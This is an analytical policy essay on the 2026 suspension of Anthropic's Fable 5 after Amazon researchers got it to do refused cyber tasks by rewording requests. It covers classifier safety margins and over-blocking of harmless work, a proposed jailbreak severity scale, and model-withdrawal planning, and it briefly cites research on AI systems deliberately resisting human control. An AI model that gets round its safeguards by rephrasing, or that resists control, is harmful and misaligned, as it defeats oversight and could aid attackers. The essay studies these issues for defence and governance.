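An objection that is harder to answer is that one bypass may be a sign of others. Fable 5 refused a task under one description and did it under another, which suggests that its safeguards depended too much on a request's wording. Someone less scrupulous than Amazon's researchers might have kept rephrasing requests until the model did something worse.

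A minor jailbreak is close to inevitable, so it is poor evidence of a major one. Suppose a minor jailbreak turns up in the first week 95 percent of the time when a model's deeper defences are sound, and always when they are weak. After seeing one, an official who began with even odds that the defences were weak should move only to about 51 percent. The speed and simplicity of Amazon's method should count for more, but how much more is a guess.

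A better test is to search directly for a worse jailbreak. By June 30 nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and Anthropic had classed every reported one as minor. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the public had had access to the model for only three days.

### What weaker models could do

During the suspension, Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Every model Anthropic tried could match Fable 5 on the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (the smallest of the group), Sonnet 4.6, three versions of Opus, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

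The result is strong evidence about what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, an attacker would gain nothing by getting it from Fable 5. The open letter makes the same point and names some of the same models, but it adds little independent evidence, because Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced on harder code, because a stronger and a weaker model may both find easy flaws. To measure the danger officials feared, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and GPT-5.5 cannot, and check whether Fable 5 then performed like Mythos 5. Anthropic writes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its post describes no such experiment and omits the prompts, number of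 attempts and success rates for the tests the company did run.

| Test | Who ran it | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair requests on code with known and planted flaws | Amazon | Fable 5 did work it had refused under another description | Whether the technique reached abilities other models lack |
| The same flaws given to other models | Anthropic | Several weaker models could find them | How Fable 5 would do on harder flaws |
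| The single exploit demonstration | Anthropic | Every model tested could produce it | Whether Fable 5 could exploit flaws that defeat other models |
| Check of Amazon's claim | NSA | It believed someone could remove the guardrails, according to unnamed sources | How much harm would follow |
| Old and new safeguards | CAISI | "Extraordinarily strong", by Anthropic's account | The design and scores, which neither side has described |

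CAISI's view matters most here because it tested the safeguards and does not sell the model, but the public accounts of that view come from others. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and the revised safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A US official told Axios that Anthropic came to Washington wanting to prove it had already resolved everything, but CAISI and the NSA replied that its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then had to make further fixes.

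Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still fail against one known technique. Lutnick's public statement does not help much, since he said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*). None of these accounts says whether CAISI agreed with Anthropic that weaker models could do the same work, the claim that most needed an outside check.

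### The safety margin

Anthropic attributes Fable 5's original refusal to the safety margin, meaning the probably innocent requests that its classifiers block on purpose. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose users send a million programming requests, of which 100 are harmful. A moderate classifier stops 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest, or about 10,000. A stricter one stops 99 and wrongly blocks 3 percent, or about 30,000. The stricter classifier therefore stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 20,000 more harmless ones. That may be justified if each of the four could help someone attack a hospital, but users will notice the extra refusals before any benefit. According to CyberScoop, security workers were joking on launch day about Fable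 5's refusals to do basic defensive tasks.

In a post after the model's return, Anthropic described what the classifiers should block:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as testing a network by breaking into it, or writing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust.
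- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers let many of these requests through and block a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and repairing simple or known flaws. Any blocks here are probably mistakes.

Most of what Amazon reported fits the last two groups, which is why Anthropic calls it a minor intrusion into the margin. The exploit demonstration is harder to categorize. Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, and it lists exploit development as high-risk. But it describes the whole finding as routine defensive work, presumably because the flaw was simple and other models could produce the same code. An official using the same categories could reasonably conclude that the demonstration went past the margin and was something the classifiers are meant to block.

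If a lab blocks a wide margin of harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, many bypasses will only get the model to answer harmless requests. A bypass is then weaker evidence of danger than it would be if the lab blocked only dangerous requests. If a government counted every bypass as a failure, labs would have a reason to shrink the margin, because a model that refuses fewer requests has fewer refusals to bypass.

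### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic says the classifier it trained during the suspension blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99 percent figure applies to one technique and does not measure how well the classifier handles approaches that nobody has reported yet. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic's monitoring would have many chances to detect them. Protection comes from the classifier and the monitoring together, and the figure covers only the classifier.

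Anthropic admits that the classifier flags innocent requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It has not said how much more often, and users would need that number to judge whether the fix was worth it. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She seems to have been right that the attempt would weaken it, but wrong that the behaviour could not be fixed, at least for the exact technique.

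### Whether the June standard would halt every launch

Officials' statements fit at least two narrower rules better than a rule to remove any model with any jailbreak. Anthropic's conclusion does follow from the broader rule, because every model has some jailbreaks and so none could stay on the market.

One option is to remove a model with a known bypass only if its underlying abilities are exceptional. An administration official had said that no other company's model had passed the bar set by Mythos, so in early June this rule would have affected only Anthropic, and the claim about halting the whole industry was an exaggeration. But the rule would soon cover the whole frontier as other models caught up. Within two weeks, a source described GPT-5.6 as having "Mythos-like" capability, which made the claim less of an exaggeration, and Moussouris expected many other models, including open-weight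 ones, to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months.

The other option is to remove a model only while a known bypass remains unfixed. David Sacks suggested something close to this when he said, according to Tom's Hardware, that the administration wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Labs could still launch models under this rule. But a model could go offline after any new jailbreak report and stay offline until its developer trained a fix, and customers would have little reason to build on a product that might be withdrawn every few weeks.

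The launch of GPT-5.6 on July 9 is the best evidence of what the government would do. Forkast reports that UK AISI's findings suggested jailbreaks potentially more severe than those in Fable 5, yet OpenAI released the model broadly. Penligent, a security vendor, cautions that no public evidence shows an ordinary ChatGPT user could reproduce the institute's attacks. It adds that a successful bypass may leave much of a model's hacking ability intact, which is what officials had feared about Fable 5.

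So the industry did not halt, but only because the government did not apply to OpenAI the standard that Anthropic had attributed to it. Officials could defend the difference because they had reviewed GPT-5.6 during a limited preview, and OpenAI's tests suggested that the model could not attack hardened targets from start to finish by itself. Even so, both companies had models with known weaknesses, and the company with the apparently milder weakness lost its model for 18 days. The return of Fable 5 also suggests that the government did not hold to the standard Anthropic described. According to press accounts in June, officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, but they settled for a classifier that stops one technique almost every time.

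### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

As a remedy, Anthropic has proposed a common scale, which it developed with partners in Project Glasswing and published as an early draft in early July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

An evaluator scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

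- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
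- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0.

The evaluator adds the scores to get a provisional level. People cannot lower that level, but they can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick repair or the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software. A score of 0 for capability gain overrides everything else, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

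*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a common database attack, of the kind found in tutorials, is rated CJS-0. Anthropic also imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Finding it before anyone else would have given an attacker an enormous advantage, but finding it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

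### Scoring the June finding

Applied to Amazon's report, the scale gives an answer only after someone settles the question that divided Anthropic and the government.

| Criterion | Case for a low score | Case for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration | The comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report |
| Breadth | It unlocked one type of behaviour | The researchers used it on both known and newly planted flaws |
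| Ease of weaponisation | They needed several manual steps to produce scripts | It began with a request any programmer might make |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately | Amazon found it in about two days, and a public description followed within a week of launch |

A small disagreement about capability gain can change the result substantially. Anthropic's test results put capability gain at 0, so the finding is rated CJS-0 and the other three criteria are not counted. An evaluator who thought the technique might help with harder flaws, and gave it one point for capability gain, would have to add the scores for the other three. Discoverability alone could then contribute a full score, because the technique was public by June 15.

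Moussouris defended Anthropic by arguing that nobody could remove the behaviour without damaging the model. That argument would also count against Anthropic, because the draft lists the lack of a quick repair as one reason for raising a score. The draft does not make clear whether anyone still has the discretion to raise a score once a zero has stopped the scoring.

The scale also leaves out most of the government's argument. It scores what a technique has unlocked, but not the abilities that safeguards still block or the chance that a similar technique would unlock them. Its closest provision is an option to raise a score when several open findings are more dangerous together.

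The draft also does not name a severity level at which a developer should withdraw its model. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. A company could follow the scale, rate a jailbreak CJS-4, and keep the model online while it worked on a patch.

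A few days earlier, CNAS proposed a rival test that addresses some of these problems. It would grade a jailbreak's universality, the danger of what it unlocks, and how widely people could obtain the jailbreak, which roughly match Anthropic's criteria. It would also grade depth, meaning whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or an extended agent task. The depth criterion would have separated Amazon's finding from UK AISI's more clearly than the CJS scale does. CNAS also lists responses of increasing strength, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access, but it doesn't say which score should trigger which response.

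### Who should do the scoring

The two proposals differ most over who decides. Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, several of which sell frontier models that the scale would apply to. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive new reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity.

A lab that scores its own jailbreaks has an interest in low scores, and the rule about capability gain makes them easy to get because the lab can choose which models and tasks to compare, as Anthropic did in June. A Lawfare commentary argues that when officials raised Amazon's concern, Anthropic "blew them off". People close to Anthropic deny this, but readers who believe the commentary are unlikely to trust the company to grade the next report.

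Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools can also understate the risk, even when the evaluator is honest. Each time a lab releases a model with better hacking skills, the baseline rises and the next jailbreak scores lower. Ten small steps could each score near zero but together make attackers far more capable. Log4Shell is an easy case because defenders had years to repair it. They don't have that time when the baseline rises because a rival released a more dangerous model last month.

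Anthropic's best reply is that people can raise a score on the scale but not lower it, so a company that wants a low score has to get it from the formula. Outsiders can check that reasoning if the company publishes it. Anthropic also says that it used feedback from the government, wants criticism, and expects the draft to change. Amazon's participation helps a little, since Amazon reported the jailbreak that started the dispute. Labs also know things about their own safeguards that any evaluator would need.

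Having the government do the scoring would remove the commercial conflict of interest but introduce others. The NSA was reportedly pressing for export controls before Fable 5 launched, so it was not a neutral judge of whether the jailbreak justified them. A sensible division of labor might be for the lab to run the comparison and for CAISI to repeat it on tasks of CAISI's choosing, then publish the result with sensitive details removed. In June, that would have taken longer than an afternoon but much less than 18 days.

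The White House and Anthropic discussed a shared approach. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff to building a shared* (2026) relays a Politico report that negotiators wanted benchmarks for how far a jailbreak got past the safeguards, which abilities it exposed and what its real consequences were. These benchmarks would have combined the two standards. In July Anthropic also opened a programme to collect possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service researchers use to report security flaws.

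No other lab or government agency is known to have adopted the CJS scale since then. The government's nearest equivalent, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is still a draft, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments on it until February 22, 2027. SI stands for "super intelligence", and uplift means the extra ability a model gives its user.

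## How far a lab can plan for sudden withdrawal

Anthropic could not have known that an order would arrive three days after launch, that it would rest on a legal power nobody had used before, or that the Commerce Department would issue it. The company may have had some warning, because the White House says it had already threatened export controls over an earlier dispute. Still, a lab's plan will usually fail if it depends on correctly guessing the date, the legal basis and the authority behind an order.

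A lab can plan for which users an order might affect without predicting why it would be issued. Italy's 2023 order affected people in one country, the Pentagon's designation affected one group of customers, and the June order affected foreigners everywhere. Each time, someone had to stop certain people from using a model and find them a substitute. A lab would face the same tasks if its own staff discovered a dangerous fault.

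### A plan from 2023

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the think tank IAPS, is an early and unusually detailed plan for what a developer should do when a model proves dangerous after release. It draws on the way cybersecurity teams handle break-ins and covers only models whose developer still controls access.

Their paper describes five kinds of correction. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable features or filter outputs, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. The developer can also combine these measures. If someone used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, for example, the developer might keep the model running for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous version until it had a fix.

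The work falls into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of the paper's practical advice is about preparation. The developer should write down what would trigger each correction and who may order it, agree on substitutes with customers who could suffer serious harm from an outage, and include the right to restrict the model in its contracts. A contract that guarantees minimum uptime should make an exception for emergencies, or the developer will be under pressure to bring back a dangerous model too soon.

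O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products came to depend on them. Microsoft had taken down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had taken down its science model Galactica after three days, before many people relied on either. Customers now come to depend on a new model almost immediately. Fable 5 lasted three days, like Galactica, but by then GitHub had built it into Copilot and businesses were using it in their daily work.

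The plan does not cover a case like June 2026, in which a government demands a withdrawal that the company considers a mistake. In all three of the paper's invented scenarios, the company itself decides that its model is too dangerous and then informs the authorities. In one, the head of the security team shuts a model down while the chief executive is asleep.

### Later research on AI incidents

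Much of the later research deals with a more extreme emergency, in which people lose control of an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reviews plans from the research organisation RAND, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. For accidents, the paper itself proposes automatic circuit breakers, like the halts that stop trading when share prices collapse. For cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control, it proposes measures that people escalate step by step, up to shutting down networks or power.

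June's dispute was far less serious, but responders should still follow one of the paper's rules and remove the threat before they relax the measures that contain it. Otherwise they recreate the conditions that led to the emergency.

Few laws address returning a stopped system to service. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation could resume. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents of harm from AI, and in roughly 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. In cases involving AI agents where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly technical. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could switch the models off,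 but it could not limit the shutdown to the users the order covered.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for separate, tested playbooks for providers, their customers and regulators. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that companies, computing providers and agencies rehearse emergencies together. It also recommends reviews that don't assign blame, so that the people closest to an incident will be honest about it.

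Anthropic once promised something similar. Its policy at the time, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), said the company would develop procedures for severe jailbreaks, including "restricting access in safety emergencies", and would run exercises. The paper scored this commitment at 50 percent, partly because the policy promised future procedures instead of describing existing ones. The policy also did not mention sharing information with outsiders during an incident, which became one of the main problems in June.

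### Lessons from aircraft and medicines

Perez cites the grounding of aircraft as a precedent for stopping AI systems. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. The agency cleared the aircraft to fly again 20 months later, but required changes to its flight software and new training for pilots. It could set these conditions because it had certified the aircraft against published standards. No US agency certifies frontier models, so officials had no comparable standard to refer to in June.

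The evidence also differed, because crash investigators had wreckage and flight recorders, whereas officials in June feared a disaster that had not happened. In 2019 the agency let planes already in the air finish their flights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work "stopped mid-task" when it went offline. A lab could copy the aviation rule by letting running jobs finish while refusing new ones, but only if the order allowed it, and Lutnick's letter took effect immediately.

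Most drug recalls in the United States are formally voluntary, though companies often act at the request of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by the danger to health, and that danger helps determine whether a company retrieves the product only from wholesalers or also from pharmacies and patients. AI labs have no equivalent, since even the proposed severity scale for jailbreaks includes no criteria for withdrawing a model.

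A lab cannot withdraw part of a model that every customer shares, whereas a drug company can often recall one contaminated batch and leave the rest on sale. The lab's nearest equivalent is to block one kind of request, which is roughly what Anthropic's new classifier does. Consent also matters less for AI than for medicine. A patient can discuss a medicine's risks with a doctor and accept them, because they fall mainly on the patient, but a programmer using Fable 5 cannot accept the risk of a cyberattack on behalf of the hospital that might suffer it.

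O'Brien and colleagues draw on several vaccine trials that companies paused in 2020 after participants fell ill. In such cases, an independent safety board investigates and recommends whether to restart the trial, restart it slowly or keep it stopped. Regulators then review the recommendation. This procedure would have suited the dispute over Fable 5, because neither the company nor a single government department makes the judgement alone. But it can be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. Pausing a trial also differs from withdrawing a model in that it doesn't take a product away from people who already rely on it.

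### The parts of a withdrawal plan

Anthropic was better prepared to turn its models off than to bring them back.

| Part of the plan | What Anthropic had in June 2026 | What it lacked or has not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to switch off | The ability to stop both models in one evening | A published rule on who decides |
| Limits by country or user | A ban on use from China; a list of organisations with Mythos 5 | A reliable way to check nationality |
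| Fallback model | Claude Opus 4.8 | An automatic switch for software that called Fable 5 directly |
| Notice to customers | A public statement and an error message naming the fallback | Earlier warning for critical customers |
| Foreign staff and researchers | An exemption for its own staff, for Mythos 5 only, after two weeks | An arrangement that applied from the first day |
| Government contact | Working relations with several departments | An agreed way to handle a disputed finding |
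| Cloud partners | Partners that cut off access the same evening | A simultaneous return on all platforms |
| Preserved evidence | 30 days of customer data and the original safeguards | The government's evidence in writing |
| Tests for return | CAISI's tests of the new classifier | Criteria agreed before the dispute |

A plan should first settle who may switch a model off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that several people could share this authority, citing the Andon cord at Toyota, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. That suits a danger engineers can see, such as a sudden flood of harmful outputs, better than a disputed government demand, where somebody has to judge whether the demand is lawful and what refusing might lead to. The lab should name deputies who can make that decision if the chief executive is unavailable. By one account, Anthropic offered officials other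 executives on June 12, but it is not publicly known whether any of them could have agreed to a withdrawal.

Partial limits are harder to prepare than a complete shutdown. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a catalogue of how companies respond to AI incidents, treats restrictions on a region or sector as a separate kind of response, such as OpenAI's block in Italy. A lab can restrict access roughly by location. To prepare for an order to restrict it by nationality, Anthropic would have had to check the identity documents of some of the "hundreds of millions of people" to whom it says it had deployed the model, and store very sensitive data that it might never need.

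A cheaper option is to keep a list of organisations that have verified their own staff, and to serve only those organisations in an emergency. Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 in much this way, and a list prepared in advance might have shortened the wait.

Anthropic had a fallback model, Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. But according to Simon Willison's log, software that called Fable 5 directly got only an error message, so someone had to change the software. Switching automatically to Opus 4.8 would have prevented many failures, but it is risky for users such as a bank, which may need to test a model before letting it handle customers' money. An older model can also share the fault that led to the withdrawal. In one of the 2023 scenarios, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked them all for the same behaviour.

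*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) explains that software providers normally warn developers well before removing something their programs depend on. After a sudden order, a lab can at best decide whom to tell first. O'Brien and colleagues would start with safety-critical customers, such as developers of mental health or cybersecurity apps, and notify individual subscribers by email and a public announcement. Anthropic published its statement almost an hour before Willison lost access, so customers who happened to see it had a little time to prepare.

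The order also restricted people who could help repair the safeguards, including Anthropic's foreign employees and, by its wording, British researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who had tested those safeguards before launch. A lab could draft licence applications for key staff and outside testers in advance, and make sure no essential repair depends on one person who might lose access. It should be careful about assigning jobs by nationality, which would be unfair to employees and could be illegal.

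Anthropic says it had worked for weeks with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director, but the two sides had no agreed procedure for handling a finding they interpreted differently. Such a procedure could have given both sides a few hours to reproduce the finding and required a named official to give the reasons in writing. Anthropic could have proposed this before launch, though the government would have had to agree. The company has since begun setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

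Cloud partners need instructions for both withdrawing a model and restoring it. AWS cut off Fable 5 on the evening of the order but restored it later than Anthropic did. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to require by contract that any partner holding a copy of the weights carry out corrections. Without that requirement, a partner could keep a model online after its developer had withdrawn it.

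A lab should start collecting evidence before anyone agrees on what it means. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes spending the first six hours preserving evidence, when people may know only that something unusual has happened. Anthropic was fairly well placed to do this because it had 30 days of customers' data and had evidently kept the old safeguards, since CAISI later tested them. A lab should also keep notes of its calls with officials and ask for their evidence in writing. These records could settle disputes like the one over whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw.

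Perez describes the return of Mythos 5 and then Fable 5 as a staged reopening that depended on evidence, something most rules on stopping AI neglect. But the two sides improvised it. A lab could publish its own tests in advance, in which outsiders would repeat the reported technique, try variations of it, and measure how many harmless requests the repair blocks. A government might demand more, but negotiations would start from a written proposal. The plan also has to cover a model that the lab cannot repair, which O'Brien and colleagues say the company should consider retiring permanently.

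### An invented example of the costs

A lab can also reduce the damage by releasing the model in stages, so that fewer people depend on it if a withdrawal order arrives. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely a withdrawal is. The figures below are invented.

Suppose each day of full access is worth 1 unit to the lab. A forced withdrawal lasts 18 days and loses the lab another 30 units in trust, for a total loss of 48 units. If the lab instead released the model to a small group for 14 days, it would lose 0.8 units a day, or 11.2 units in total, and the chance of a forced withdrawal would fall to 2 percent. The expected loss from that remaining risk is 0.02 × 48 = 0.96 units.

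If *p* is the chance of withdrawal after an immediate full release, staging is cheaper for the lab when:

48*p* > 11.2 + 0.96

*p* > 12.16 / 48 ≈ 0.253

The lab should therefore stage the release only if it thinks an immediate launch has more than about a 25 percent chance of ending in withdrawal. That threshold is high, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If a seven-day preview reduced the risk just as much, the threshold would fall to about 14 percent. No lab can estimate the chance of withdrawal with much confidence, because the US government has forced a frontier model offline only once.

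This calculation counts only the lab's own losses, but a safety framework exists to protect the public. Including the public's losses could raise or lower the threshold, and the lab's revenue, though the easiest figure to estimate, may matter least. Suppose a day of full access is worth another 2 units to users. Staging then costs 33.6 units and a withdrawal costs 84, so the threshold rises to 42 percent. If an immediate release also adds a 1 percent chance of a cyberattack that would do 2,000 units of harm, staging prevents 20 units of expected harm and the threshold falls to about 18 percent. If the attack would do twice as much harm, staging would be worthwhile even with no risk of government intervention.

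### Whether this belongs in a safety policy

One could object that preparing for political intervention is business continuity rather than safety, because it protects the company's revenue. The two goals could also conflict, since a lab that fears officials might choose the launch plan they prefer over one that would better protect the public. It might also present lobbying and legal defence as safety work.

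Sudden removal can itself make people less safe. More than 150 organisations had access to Mythos in early June, and many companies were using it to find flaws in software before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the shutdown would shorten the limited time defenders had to prepare. She also warned that broad restrictions on foreigners could "slow patching" and push teams towards workarounds that are harder to see. These were predictions, and nobody is known to have linked a break-in to the 18 days without Fable 5. But such harm is plausible, especially from withdrawing a model whose main permitted use was defence.

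Preparation also makes it easier for a lab to withdraw a model for its own reasons. A chief executive who knows that hospitals have a tested substitute can act on an alarming report sooner than one who fears that their systems will fail. Gruetzemacher makes this argument about governments: leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they expect its side effects to be manageable. By the same logic, officials might order unnecessary withdrawals more readily once customers can cope with them. That risk seems smaller than the risk of leaving customers without a substitute in a real emergency.

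One way to separate the two kinds of planning is to ask whether a measure would still be useful if the lab itself had found the danger. Fallback models, notice to critical customers, instructions for cloud partners, preserved evidence and tests for returning the model to service would all be useful, so they belong in a safety framework. A campaign to change officials' minds would not be, and nationality checks mostly would not be either, since a dangerous model is rarely dangerous only when foreigners use it.

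### What customers can do

Customers have to plan for the loss of a model even if the lab has an excellent plan. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a June guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to find every system that could call a restricted model, even indirectly. This is hard because some tools adopt the newest model automatically, so a company may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. The firm also recommends checking which foreign employees have access and recording when the company stopped using the model and what replaced it.

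*When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications whose model had disappeared, found that some failed silently, catching the error and passing it on as if it were the model's answer. A customer service tool that failed this way could keep sending nonsense to the public, which may be worse than an obvious outage.

Many companies name human staff as their fallback. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that staff count as a fallback only if the company still employs enough people who know the work and practise it regularly. If an insurer has replaced its claims department with AI, the manual process in its emergency plan may no longer exist. The paper also recommends building software so that the company can replace one provider's model with another's.

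*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) gives similar advice to armed forces. It recommends that they convert every model's output into a common format and keep their rules on when to escalate or stop in their own systems, instead of relying only on a supplier's hidden settings. It also recommends deciding in advance how to operate with less capable tools when a model is unavailable.

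A second American supplier protects a customer against an order aimed at one company, but much less against a policy that applies to any model of a given capability. A bank that moved from Fable 5 to OpenAI in mid-June could not have counted on immediate access to GPT-5.6, because two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit that model too.

### Europe and AI under national control

Foreign governments saw the order as a warning about their own dependence. Nolan reports that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Another MP, Tom Tugendhat, argued that Britain had put safety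 regulation ahead of building competitive AI.

These politicians want "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data under national control. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, agree with the diagnosis but doubt that most countries can build frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models. The cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. National data centres do not remove the dependence either, because about 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

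A more realistic goal is to run other people's models on domestic computers, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost a country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. If the government already holds an open-weight model, no foreign authority can switch it off. But that model may be much weaker than the best closed ones. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in a widely used browser component. It never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. A country that fell back on such a model would have useful help with routine defence but would trail attackers with better models.

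Governments could also restrict the supply of open models. According to reports in July, the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep lawfully obtained copies of the weights and enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips for that model. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to include the loss of foreign models in their national risk registers and in the emergency plans of critical services.

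None of this gives a country secure access to the best American models. Allies would need promises from Washington for that, and the history of satellite navigation suggests promises may not be enough. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.
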